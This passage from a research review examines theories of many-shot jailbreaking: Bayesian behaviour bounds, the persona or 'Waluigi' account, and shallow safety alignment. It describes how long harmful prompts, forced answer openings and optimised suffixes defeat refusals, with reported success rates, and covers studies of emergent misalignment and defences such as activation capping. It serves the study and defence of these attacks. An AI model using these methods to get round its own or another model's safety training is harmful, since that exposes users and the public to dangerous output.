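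In the first measurement, the original chat model served as the good component. The stand-in generated prompts, and the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the stand-in's next few words. For agreeableness, the divergence between the models stayed at about 20 nats or more as the prompts grew, roughly twice the value for anti-immigration. The chat model continued to avoid the bad behaviour.

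In the second experiment, the chat model stood for the whole mixture. Its predictions moved towards the stand-in's as the prompt grew, as the theory predicts. A line fitted to the first three sentences implied that the model's behaviour would switch at about three sentences. The researchers then sampled 32 responses after each sentence of ten prompts and classified them by hand. After one sentence, all the responses were well-behaved. Behaviour deteriorated at about the predicted length, and the default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The classification used only the first sentence of each response, so a response that began badly and then recovered counted as bad.

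The two experiments reached opposite outcomes with the same chat model, but their prompts were formatted differently. The first separated the statements with line breaks, while the second used the markers that delimit instructions in Llama 2's chat format. Wolf and colleagues explain that they chose line breaks to keep the model resistant enough to serve as the good component, and that the chat markers misaligned it. The result therefore depends on more than the number of bad sentences.

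The estimate of α is also inconsistent with the split it is meant to describe. If the bad component has weight α, the model gives every passage at least α times the probability that the component gives it. The total divergence between component and model over a passage therefore cannot exceed log 1/α. But the fitted line starts at log 1/α and falls to zero over three sentences, so the divergence adds up to twice that limit (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2 times log 1/α). For the line to describe a real component, the true value of log 1/α would have to be at least double the estimated value. The paper acknowledges that its values are approximate and that the stand-in is not a true component.

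The same check gives a worse result for the prompts with line breaks, where ten sentences at 20 nats each would require log 1/α to be at least 200. In that format, the stand-in either is not a component of the chat model or has a tiny weight. The experiments show that text from an ill-behaved model can misalign Llama 2, but they do not show that the required component exists.

### The conjecture about RLHF

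The team repeated the second experiment on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had no RLHF training. Some bad responses appeared after a single sentence, and the change was smoother than in the chat model. The estimate of β was 1 to 2 nats per sentence, about a fifth of the chat model's value.

This led to a conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β, making bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out. The switch comes at about (log 1/α)/β sentences, so lowering α delays it and raising β brings it forward. Suppose that training raises log 1/α from 6 to 24 and β from 1.5 to 7.5. The bad component becomes about 66 million times less likely at the start, yet the switch comes after 3.2 sentences instead of 4.

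Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open, and their comparison supports it only weakly. They used line breaks for the pretrained model and chat markers for the chat model, so the difference in β may partly reflect the format. In their work on many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues found that further safety training mainly raised the power law's intercept and barely changed its slope. These parameters do not correspond exactly to α and β, but a large rise in β should have made the curves fall faster.

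### Whether a nonzero probability is enough

The popular version of the claim has a simple counterexample. If a model writes a harmful sentence with probability 1 in 1,000 whatever text comes before it, the behaviour has a nonzero probability. But no prompt can make it more likely, so the expected score stays at 0.998.

Theorem 1 does not apply to this model because the model has no persistently bad component. The probability of n harmful sentences in a row is 0.001^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a component that kept producing such sentences could not have a fixed weight above zero. The popular claim holds here only in the trivial sense that someone who samples 3,000 sentences has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful one.

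The theorem therefore requires a model whose bad behaviour persists once it has started. This is plausible for many language models, because they tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. But the framework assumes a component that stays bad after every prompt, even one full of refusals and apologies. The proof of Theorem 1 uses this assumption only for the prompt it constructs, so a weaker one would be enough.

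The distinguishability assumption can fail too. If the good component includes enough text in which an assistant complies many times and then refuses, as in the third hypothesis of the Bayesian account, β falls to zero and the theorem gives no finite prompt length. The conclusion that only removing a behaviour is safe therefore holds only if both assumptions remain true after training.

The claim open to doubt is that a model's distribution over text can be split into two components, one of which stays bad, remains distinguishable from the other, and has enough weight for (log 1/α)/β to be a practical prompt length. Bayes' rule itself is not in doubt, since any distribution over text can be split in two in countless ways, and conditioning on a prompt reweights the parts by definition. This is as true of a table of word frequencies as of Llama 2, so the calculation does not show that a model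 infers anything about the assistant's character.

Wolf and colleagues offer indirect evidence for such a split. A linear classifier could distinguish desirable from undesirable statements using the internal representations of two small Llama models, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. They argue that this separation gives an approximate split of the next-token probabilities. But the theorem requires a split of the probabilities of whole passages, into components whose behaviour stays consistent from one sentence to the next. A classifier could separate the statements perfectly even if the model had no tendency to continue producing undesirable ones.

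### Finding the prompt and fitting it into the context window

Theorem 1 establishes that a prompt exists but doesn't give an attacker a way to find it, because the construction draws text from the bad component, which nobody can access directly. Another theorem shows that success doesn't depend on one rare prompt. If someone could sample from the bad component, 90% of samples would work at some length between about 5 and 40 sentences, depending on which of the paper's estimates apply.

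An attacker has to use a substitute for the bad component. A fine-tuned model worked as the substitute on Llama 2, whose weights are public, but an attacker who can fine-tune a model to behave badly has little need to jailbreak it. Against a closed model, the attacker would have to use text from elsewhere. The examples in many-shot jailbreaking are one such substitute, since the bad component would presumably also produce text in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

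The prompt must also fit into the context window. Wolf and colleagues note that limits on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, because a smaller α requires a longer prompt. Such a limit would be useless if a few sentences are enough, as they estimate. But the attacks on Claude 2.0 suggest that each shot provides much weaker evidence, in which case a limit could matter, although a window of a million tokens has room for thousands of examples.

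### Chat training and the user's text

The theorems treat the prompt and the answer as a single passage drawn from one distribution, but chat training treats them differently. RLHF changes the probabilities of the model's responses, and developers commonly exclude the user's words from the supervised fine-tuning objective. The model still gives some probability to every possible user message, so the theorems apply to a chat model whenever their assumptions hold.

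However, α and β become harder to interpret, because training on responses changes the probability of each kind of answer after each kind of prompt rather than lowering a single weight on all ill-behaved text. It may also leave the model's predictions of user text much as they were after pretraining. If the good and bad components predict the user's words about equally well, those words provide little evidence for either component, and most of the evidence has to come from text that the model processes as the assistant's. The effect of the chat markers on Llama 2 is consistent with this, though Wolf and colleagues did not vary the markers in a controlled test.

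A bound measured in sentences is therefore a poor guide to a chat model's robustness, because the same sentence can have a large effect in one role and almost none in another. The model's behaviour after hundreds of unusual exchanges also depends on how well its training generalises to them, which Theorem 1 cannot predict.

### Later impossibility results

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, also argued that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but their proof compares the numbers of harmful and safe responses. They list the possible responses on a harmful topic and represent the model's behaviour as a point in the space of all probability distributions over that list. In the "harmful zone" of this space, the total probability of harmful responses reaches a small threshold. An attacker can reword a request without changing its topic, which moves the point by a limited distance.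 The chance that the attacker can reach the harmful zone is at least

1 - c × (1 - Φ(a))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a grows with the attacker's reach and with the share of listed responses that are harmful. The number c measures how densely training concentrates models in the part of the safe zone beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread. If Φ(a) is 0.99, the attacker's guaranteed probability of success is at least 90% when c is 10, but the guaranteed minimum falls to zero when c is 100. Safety training is meant to produce this kind of concentration, so "unavoidable" is too strong unless there is evidence that c is small.

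This result does not take prompt length into account, and Su and colleagues leave attacks through in-context learning to future work. They also propose changing the penalty in RLHF, which usually keeps a model close to its starting point even on harmful requests. Their version compares the model's response to a harmful request with the starting model's response to a safer wording of that request. Across 11 kinds of test on HarmBench, the change lowered the average attack success rate from 42% to 37%. The theorem does not predict the size of this modest gain.

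Filters that screen prompts before they reach the model have a different limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models accept harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof uses a model with a cryptographic key that helps the attacker disguise the prompts, so it does not show that ordinary chat models have this weakness.

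*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) studies attackers who sample many responses and need only one to be harmful. If a request gets a safe response with probability p, all k samples are safe with probability p^k. The attack's overall failure rate depends on the requests with the highest p. It falls slowly, as a power of k, if some requests have p arbitrarily close to 1, and exponentially if every p stays below some limit under 1. An automated attack on a small Llama model reduced that limit to about 0.9, so 50 samples would all be safe at most about 0.5% of the time.

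Halder and colleagues explain the change from slow to fast decline using a model from physics, the spin glass, in which many magnetic units interact at random. A long adversarial prompt corresponds to a strong magnetic field that pulls the system towards unsafe states. The same broad pattern appeared in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. But the link between prompt length and field strength is an analogy, so the theory does not predict how many shots a given model can withstand.

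Theorem 1 covers only models whose weights and internal states nobody adjusts after training. In a later paper, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, examined steering with added vectors. If these vectors cleanly separate good answers from bad ones, the behaviour expectation is at least

tanh(k × r + arctanh(B₀))

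where r is the strength of the steering, k measures how well the vectors separate the answers, and B₀ is the expectation without steering. The function tanh rises from -1 to +1, and arctanh is its inverse. With k = 1, steering of strength 3 raises an expectation of -0.9 to at least +0.91.

This guarantee is compatible with the earlier theorem because a strong enough vector exists for any given prompt, but no single strength is enough for prompts of every length. When good answers score +1 and bad ones -1, the formula amounts to adding 2kr nats to the log odds of a good answer, which is 6 nats in the example. Steering then works like a stronger prior, as Bigelow and colleagues also concluded. If k stays the same, an attacker whose sentences each supply 5 nats can cancel the 6 nats with two more sentences.

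A developer could choose a steering vector strong enough to counter the longest prompt that fits into the context window, but stronger steering makes the model less useful. For small vectors, alignment improves in proportion to the vector's strength, while the probability of a correct answer falls in proportion to the square of the strength.

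## The persona account, in which the prompt changes which character the model continues

Behaviour Expectation Bounds split a model's output into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component but do not describe either one. In the persona account, the components are characters with stable traits, called personas, and the prompt changes which one the model speaks as.

### From simulated authors to the Assistant

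The idea predates many-shot jailbreaking. In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued that a model trained to predict text learns to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role players, and Cleo Nardo applied the idea to jailbreaks in a post on "the Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's malicious counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo claimed that training a model to have a desirable property makes the exact opposite easier to bring out. The entry *Waluigi effect* on the forum LessWrong counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples. It traces the effect partly to fiction, where a friendly character may turn out to have been evil all along.

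*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, distinguishes the language model from "the Assistant", the character whose replies it predicts. To continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The same ability lets it predict what a helpful assistant would write.

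The explanation of many-shot jailbreaking has four steps.

1. In pretraining, the model learns to continue the speech of many characters, including real people, fictional villains and machines.
2. Fine-tuning gives more weight to characters who would produce the approved answers. The helpful Assistant becomes the default, but other characters keep some weight.
3. The prompt changes the weights again. A transcript in which the assistant complies with a hundred harmful requests is very unlikely if the default character is speaking, and much more likely if the speaker complies with everything.
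4. The model continues the speech of the character that now has the most weight, so it answers the last request too.

*The Persona Selection Model* describes such a prompt as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". This wording implies that the model still speaks as the Assistant, but with different traits. Conversely, in 2021 Askell and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen helpful conversations in its prompt.

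### Why a shift on one topic should spread to others

These steps are Bayesian inference with characters as the hypotheses. The persona account adds the claim that characters' traits are correlated, so evidence about one trait is also evidence about others.

Suppose a model assigns weights to three characters it might continue. The first is careful about everything, the second is reckless only about money, and the third is reckless about everything. Each gives bad advice 80% of the time on subjects where it is reckless and 1% of the time elsewhere. The table shows how examples of bad advice change these weights and the resulting chance that the model gives bad advice about friendship.

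| Examples in the prompt | Careful | Reckless about money | Reckless about everything | Bad advice on friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two on money | 1% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| A very large number on money | 0% | 91% | 9% | 8% |
| One on money, one on medicine | 12% | 10% | 78% | 63% |

Examples about money fit the second and third characters equally well, so adding more of them has almost no effect on how the model responds about friendship. A single example on another subject nearly rules out the second character. The persona account therefore predicts that diverse demonstrations will transfer further than narrow ones. How far the effect of narrow examples spreads depends on which traits appeared together in the training data.

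Marks and colleagues support the claim about bundles with results on fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and in unrelated conversations it expressed a wish to harm people. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training is known as emergent misalignment. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, went on to claim that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. The broad misbehaviour does not appear when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, which fits the persona account because writing insecure code on request shows no malice.

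### Broad misalignment from eight examples

Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. They attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined which features of the prompt produce the effect.

Each prompt contained eight pieces of harmful advice, either on finance or on extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions. The advice appeared either as an assistant's answers to users or, in the same words, as extracts from documents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

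With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the assistant format produced 30.0 percentage points more misaligned replies than the document format for finance, and 31.6 points more for sports. Under 1% of replies were misaligned in the document format. The effect appeared in all ten sets of examples. It also appeared on 35 questions chosen to have no connection with money, danger, medicine or crime, where the rates in the assistant format were 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports. For example, when one of these questions described loneliness after a move abroad, the model advised cutting off friends and family at home. People labelled 320 replies without knowing which format had produced each one, and found a similar difference.

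Other models were less susceptible. With the finance examples, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but the team collected only 32 replies per condition from each of these three. A model with a true rate of 9% would produce no misaligned replies in about 1 in 20 tests of that size. The negative result for open models is firmer, since several Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect of format even with 128 examples.

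More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini. The rate was about 40% with two to eight finance examples, then fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64 as refusals became more common. Under the persona account, the rate should have risen, because more examples provide more evidence for a reckless character. But the experiment used only one set of examples, so the decline may come from the particular examples added. The questions were also harmless, so the experiment measured how bad advice spread, not whether the model lost its disposition to refuse.

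### Whether fine-tuning and prompting have the same effect

The persona account treats training examples and examples in a prompt as the same kind of evidence about which character the model should continue. But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuned misalignment is not a change of persona. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned model's responses tended to be less harmful as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. If fine-tuning had given the model a character who is evil in general, its behavior should not improve as the subject moves away from the training data.

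The format of the training data also affected the rate of misalignment, which was an average of 52.5% lower when the same content was written as code instead of advice. The persona account doesn't easily explain this difference, because harmful medical advice should suggest much the same character in either format. Its defenders could reply that a character who writes bad code is less likely to be malicious in conversation than one who gives bad advice.

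Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with prompting four models to be evil, either by a direct instruction or by showing them eight evil answers to general questions. The correlation between distance and harm averaged -0.75 for fine-tuning on insecure code, but -0.08 for the instruction and +0.43 for the examples. The difference suggests that prompts and fine-tuning spread misbehaviour in different ways, and it is compatible with prompts changing the persona.

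However, the researchers appear to have measured distance from the fine-tuning data in all three cases. The eight examples were unrelated to that data, so there was little reason to expect their effect to decline with distance from it. A fairer test would measure distance from the examples themselves. The examples also covered eight different questions, so they do not show how far the effect of narrow examples spreads.

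### Measuring drift from the Assistant

If a model represents characters internally, researchers should be able to see a change of character before it affects an answer. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and averaged its internal activations over 1,200 responses per role to get a vector for each role.

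In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant close to the latter. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles. Adding this vector to two pretrained models made them more likely to describe themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists. The axis therefore seems to draw on characters learned in pretraining, as the first step of the persona account requires. Lindsey worked on both this paper and *The Persona Selection Model*, so the two are not independent.

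The team then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other language models acting as the users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though the users were not attempting a jailbreak.

The researchers tested whether position on the axis affects refusals by assigning a role in the first turn and making a harmful request in the second. Models that had moved further from the Assistant complied more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for only about 15–27% of the variation in compliance, partly because distance does not distinguish good characters from bad ones. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful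 answers.

Lu and colleagues also intervened on the axis directly, with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h - v × min(⟨h, v⟩ - τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the state is at 2, the formula adds 3v to bring the position up to 5. It leaves a state already above 5 unchanged. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with little change in scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

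This is causal evidence that moving a model away from the Assistant persona weakens refusals, but the jailbreaks assigned a role in the system prompt rather than supplying many examples. Marks and colleagues cite evidence closer to the many-shot case from Chen and colleagues, who found that examples in a prompt can strengthen internal vectors for traits such as "evil". Neither result shows that hundreds of harmful answers override refusals by moving a model along the Assistant Axis. Researchers could test this by applying capping to many-shot prompts and checking whether compliance still rises with the number of examples.

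### Whether a bad character is hard to dislodge

Nardo also argued that a switch to the bad character is easy to make and hard to reverse. A good character would almost never give a harmful answer, but a bad one might behave well for a while to deceive. One harmful answer is therefore strong evidence for the bad character, while good behaviour is only weak evidence against it.

Suppose a good character complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and a deceitful one complies with half of them. A harmful answer adds ln(0.5/0.001), or 6.2 nats, to the log odds of the deceitful character. A refusal subtracts ln(0.999/0.5), or 0.7 nats, so it takes nine refusals to cancel one harmful answer. If the bad character instead complies 99% of the time, a harmful answer adds 6.9 nats and a refusal subtracts 4.6, so two refusals more than cancel it. A switch would be irreversible only if the bad character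 could imitate the good one perfectly.

A many-shot prompt shows an assistant that complies every time, so it favours an openly compliant character over a deceitful one. Examples of refusal should then reverse the model's switch to the compliant character. This fits the defence in which one refusal example, placed after the harmful request, substantially reduces attack success.

Other evidence suggests that switches can be reversed. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message. This does not rule out lasting effects, because each simulated user wrote its messages in response to the conversation so far.

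*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) gave one personality instruction to models that process both images and text, then gave the opposite instruction later in the same dialogue. The later instruction mostly prevailed, but the earlier one still had some effect. For example, models told to show low openness scored 1.0 on a personality questionnaire when this was the only instruction, and 2.3 when it followed an instruction to show high openness. These were ordinary traits, and the second instruction was explicit, so the result provides little evidence about recovery from a malicious character. None of these experiments compared the number of examples needed to switch a model in each direction, which would be the most direct test of Nardo's claim.

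Researchers also disagree about whether training on a good property makes its opposite easier to elicit. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that it does not if the property is simple and the training data already contains both it and its opposite. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proves a version of the effect in a mathematical model, where strengthening a benevolent persona induces an antagonistic one. The paper also finds that bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the good persona alone, at least for small changes. But the analysis covers a single step of text generation, so it cannot show whether a bad character persists over a conversation.

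### The simpler hypothesis of copying a pattern

A language model might copy the pattern of earlier answers without inferring anything about who wrote them. If every question in the prompt gets a direct answer, the model would give a direct answer to the next one. Anil and colleagues found power laws for harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and a model can answer trivia questions without changing character. When the examples and the final request are both harmful, copying and a change of character both predict compliance.

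Misaligned answers to unrelated questions could come from a persona or from copying a style of extreme, confident advice. They look like better evidence for personas because the prompt contains no answers on those subjects to copy, but the suggestion to cut off friends and family resembles reckless financial advice in style. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to test for traits absent from the examples, such as whether reckless financial advice in the prompt makes a model lie about its own actions. Liu and colleagues counted all kinds of misaligned replies together, so their rates cannot show which explanation is correct.

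Liu and colleagues' tests of message roles are more informative. Harmful answers in the assistant's own earlier turns should be very direct evidence about its character, yet when the team put the eight answers there and then asked an unrelated question, at most 4.8% of replies were misaligned. The rate rose to 46–52% in Gemini and 19–35% in Grok when the final message also asked the model to keep to the earlier pattern. In a separate test, the team presented the examples as documents and asked the model to continue their pattern. When the documents contained safe advice, no replies were misaligned. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would also explain these results.

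An explicit request is not always necessary, though. In the main experiment, ending the prompt with an empty space for the assistant's next answer was enough to make Gemini continue the pattern. The low rates for real assistant turns count against the simplest persona account, in which the content of earlier answers alone can change the character.

Grok's results provide some evidence for the persona account. When the harmful answers appeared as the output of a software tool, under 2% of its replies were misaligned, even with the request to continue. This could be because Grok treats a tool's output as irrelevant to the assistant's character, or because developers trained it to give such text less weight. Gemini's replies, however, were almost the same for the two sources.

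### What the account leaves vague

The persona account does not specify what counts as a persona. A careful assistant who is reckless about money might be a separate character, or the same careful assistant with an unusual trait. If researchers can add characters after seeing the results, they can explain any pattern of spread, just as a freely chosen prior can explain any number of shots. Lu and colleagues made the idea measurable by fixing a list of roles in advance. But the directions they found account for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the response.

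It is also unclear how characters combine. In a mixture, as in Behaviour Expectation Bounds, each response comes from a single character. Lee and colleagues instead multiply the characters' probabilities, each raised to a power that represents its weight, and rescale the results. Suppose one character would comply with a request with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.001. With equal weights, a mixture complies 45% of the time, but the product rule gives only 9%, because one character's very low probability for an answer greatly reduces the combined probability. A small remaining weight on the Assistant would therefore protect a model more under the product rule than in a mixture.

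The account also leaves open whether a switch is sudden or gradual. A misalignment rate of 30% could mean that the model adopts a reckless character in three responses out of ten, or that every response comes from a slightly reckless character whose responses sometimes score below the judge's threshold. The full distribution of scores could distinguish these cases, with two clusters in the first and one broad cluster in the second. The drift measured by Lu and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. An average over 100 conversations can decline smoothly even if the model switches abruptly in each one, as long as the switches happen at different turns.

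Some refusals may not depend on character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening lines of a set of dangerous instructions, with no user or assistant in the text. The model always changed the subject. If only the Assistant character refused, the model should have been more likely to continue the instructions. Marks and colleagues suggest that training may add something like a simple content filter to whatever the model simulates. A prompt that changed the character would not necessarily disable such a filter.

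### What the account predicts about training

If refusals come from a character, training on that character should protect a model better than training on refusals alone. Many characters would likely refuse to help with a weapon, including one who is careful about weapons but reckless about everything else. Text showing an assistant using good judgement in varied situations rules out more of the unwanted characters.

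In a study cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues added descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data, and the finished assistant behaved better. Adding descriptions of malign systems made it behave worse. These results support the idea that models draw on characters from their training data, but the study did not compare character training with refusal training. A fair comparison would use the same amount of text for each and measure compliance as the number of shots increases.

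If character training only made the Assistant more likely at the start, a long enough prompt could still outweigh it, as with any stronger prior. To protect a model at every prompt length, training would have to change how the model interprets the transcript. For example, the Assistant could be a character who recognises that someone else may have written its earlier answers. A hundred harmful replies would then be weak evidence of what that character will do next.

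## The shallow-alignment account, in which training changes only the start of the answer

The Bayesian and persona accounts concern what a model infers from its prompt, while the shallow-alignment account concerns how its answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its response to a harmful request. If the response opens with a refusal, the rest is usually safe, but otherwise the model continues much as it would have without safety training.

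### Evidence of a shortcut

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the pretrained models they were built from, using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the responses. The chat models refused in very uniform language. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

The team then gave each model one of five refusal openings and let it write the rest. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

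| Model | No opening supplied | Refusal opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained | 68.6 | 2.1 to 16.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B, pretrained | 85.4 | 1.0 to 14.1 |
| Gemma 7B, chat | 2.1 | 0 |

Starting the answer with a few words of refusal made the pretrained models almost as safe as the chat models, presumably because in ordinary text, someone who begins by declining rarely goes on to help. Safety training can therefore produce good scores on standard tests by making those words likely and changing little else.

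To see whether it had done so, the researchers took harmful answers to the same requests and fed them to both versions of each model. At each position k, they measured the KL divergence between the two predictions for the next token:

D(k) = KL( P_chat(next token | request, first k - 1 tokens) ‖ P_base(next token | request, first k - 1 tokens) )

The divergence between the pretrained and refusal-trained models' predictions was much higher for the first few tokens of an answer than for later ones. Suppose a pretrained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, and the rest a probability of 0.2 once the opening is in place. Training that cuts the probability of the opening to 0.000001 makes the whole answer 500,000 times less likely, but the rest still has a probability of 0.2 if the opening is already there.

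Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between tuned and pretrained models also fade over the course of responses unrelated to safety. A more direct test is a forced opening, in which someone else writes the first tokens of the model's answer and the model continues it. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model gave harmful responses 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time, not far below the pretrained model's 68.6% with no forced opening. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) compared a safety-aligned model with an unaligned one, both with 13 billion parameters, and found that alignment gave no protection against forced openings.

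### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest why each stage of training changes only the start of the answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes an answer that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own responses. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, harmful openings rarely occur in training, so training rarely penalises what would follow them.

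Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical argument. After the first few words of a refusal, the pretrained model already predicts the rest well, so there is little error left for gradient descent to correct. If the model gives the next token a probability above 1 - ε, the gradient of its prediction with respect to the weights is smaller than

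C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores for each token. With ε = 0.005, the bound is a tenth of C.

The measured probabilities are too low for the theorem to guarantee much. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound implies no reduction. Lyu and colleagues say their data support a softer version of the assumption. The theorem therefore identifies a plausible cause of shallow training but does not show how strong that cause is.

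*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different cause. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the training objective. This would apply to any text, however predictable.

### Two remedies from 2024

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train Llama 2 7B chat on responses that recover after a harmful start. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to give the refusal immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the rest of the time. They also included ordinary requests in the training data to preserve the model's usefulness.

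The divergence from the pretrained model then stayed high much further into harmful answers, and attacks succeeded less often.

| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
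| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

An optimised suffix is a string that a search program finds and adds to the end of a request. It is the only one of these attacks that changes the prompt, and it was the most successful against the retrained model. Retraining made the model slightly less helpful in general, lowering its win rate against a reference model from 51.8% to 49.5%.

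The second remedy protects a model while someone else fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the first few tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues therefore limited how far those tokens could move. Their method multiplies the gradient for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + R^β)

where R is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original chat model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. When a token has become ten times as likely, w is 2% for β = 2 and 89% for β = 0.1, so training almost stops pushing the early token but continues to push the later one.

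With this constraint, Llama gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Both models still learned harmless tasks, although Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on a set of mathematics problems.

The constraint cannot stop a long prompt, because a prompt changes no weights. But the result supports the claim that much of the protection depends on the start of the answer. It also suggests a test of the gradient-descent account of in-context learning. If harmful examples in a prompt act like harmful fine-tuning, they should also change the first few tokens of the answer most.

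### From forced openings to long prompts

To apply the account to many-shot jailbreaking, let r be the probability that a response opens with a refusal, u the probability that it turns harmful after such an opening, and c the probability that it is harmful after any other opening. Then:

P(harmful response) = r × u + (1 - r) × c

As a rough illustration, if u is zero and c is 0.57 (Llama 2's rate with 40 forced tokens), a 99% probability of a refusal opening (r) gives a harmful response rate of 0.6%. If a long prompt lowers r to 10%, the rate rises to 51%. The prompt doesn't have to make the model more likely to continue a harmful answer, because safety training did little to reduce that likelihood.

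Evidence suggests that jailbreak prompts act before the answer begins. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts suppress activity along this direction. This fits the earlier finding that harmful shots move the representation of the final request away from a region associated with refusal.

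Unlike a long prompt, a forced opening cannot change a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, because that state depends only on the text up to that point. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) makes this distinction explicit. In four small models, a classifier that read the state at the last token of the prompt identified harmful requests almost perfectly, and a forced opening left that state identical. Yet the forced opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 100% to 3%. A long prompt changes how the model begins its answer, whereas a forced opening supplies the beginning for it.

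Experiments with forced openings therefore show what happens once a refusal has failed to start, but not why 256 examples should lower r further than five do. Qi and colleagues varied the number of tokens in the response, not the number of shots in the prompt. The account also does not give r as a function of n, so it has to be combined with another theory for that, such as Bayesian updating or a change of persona.

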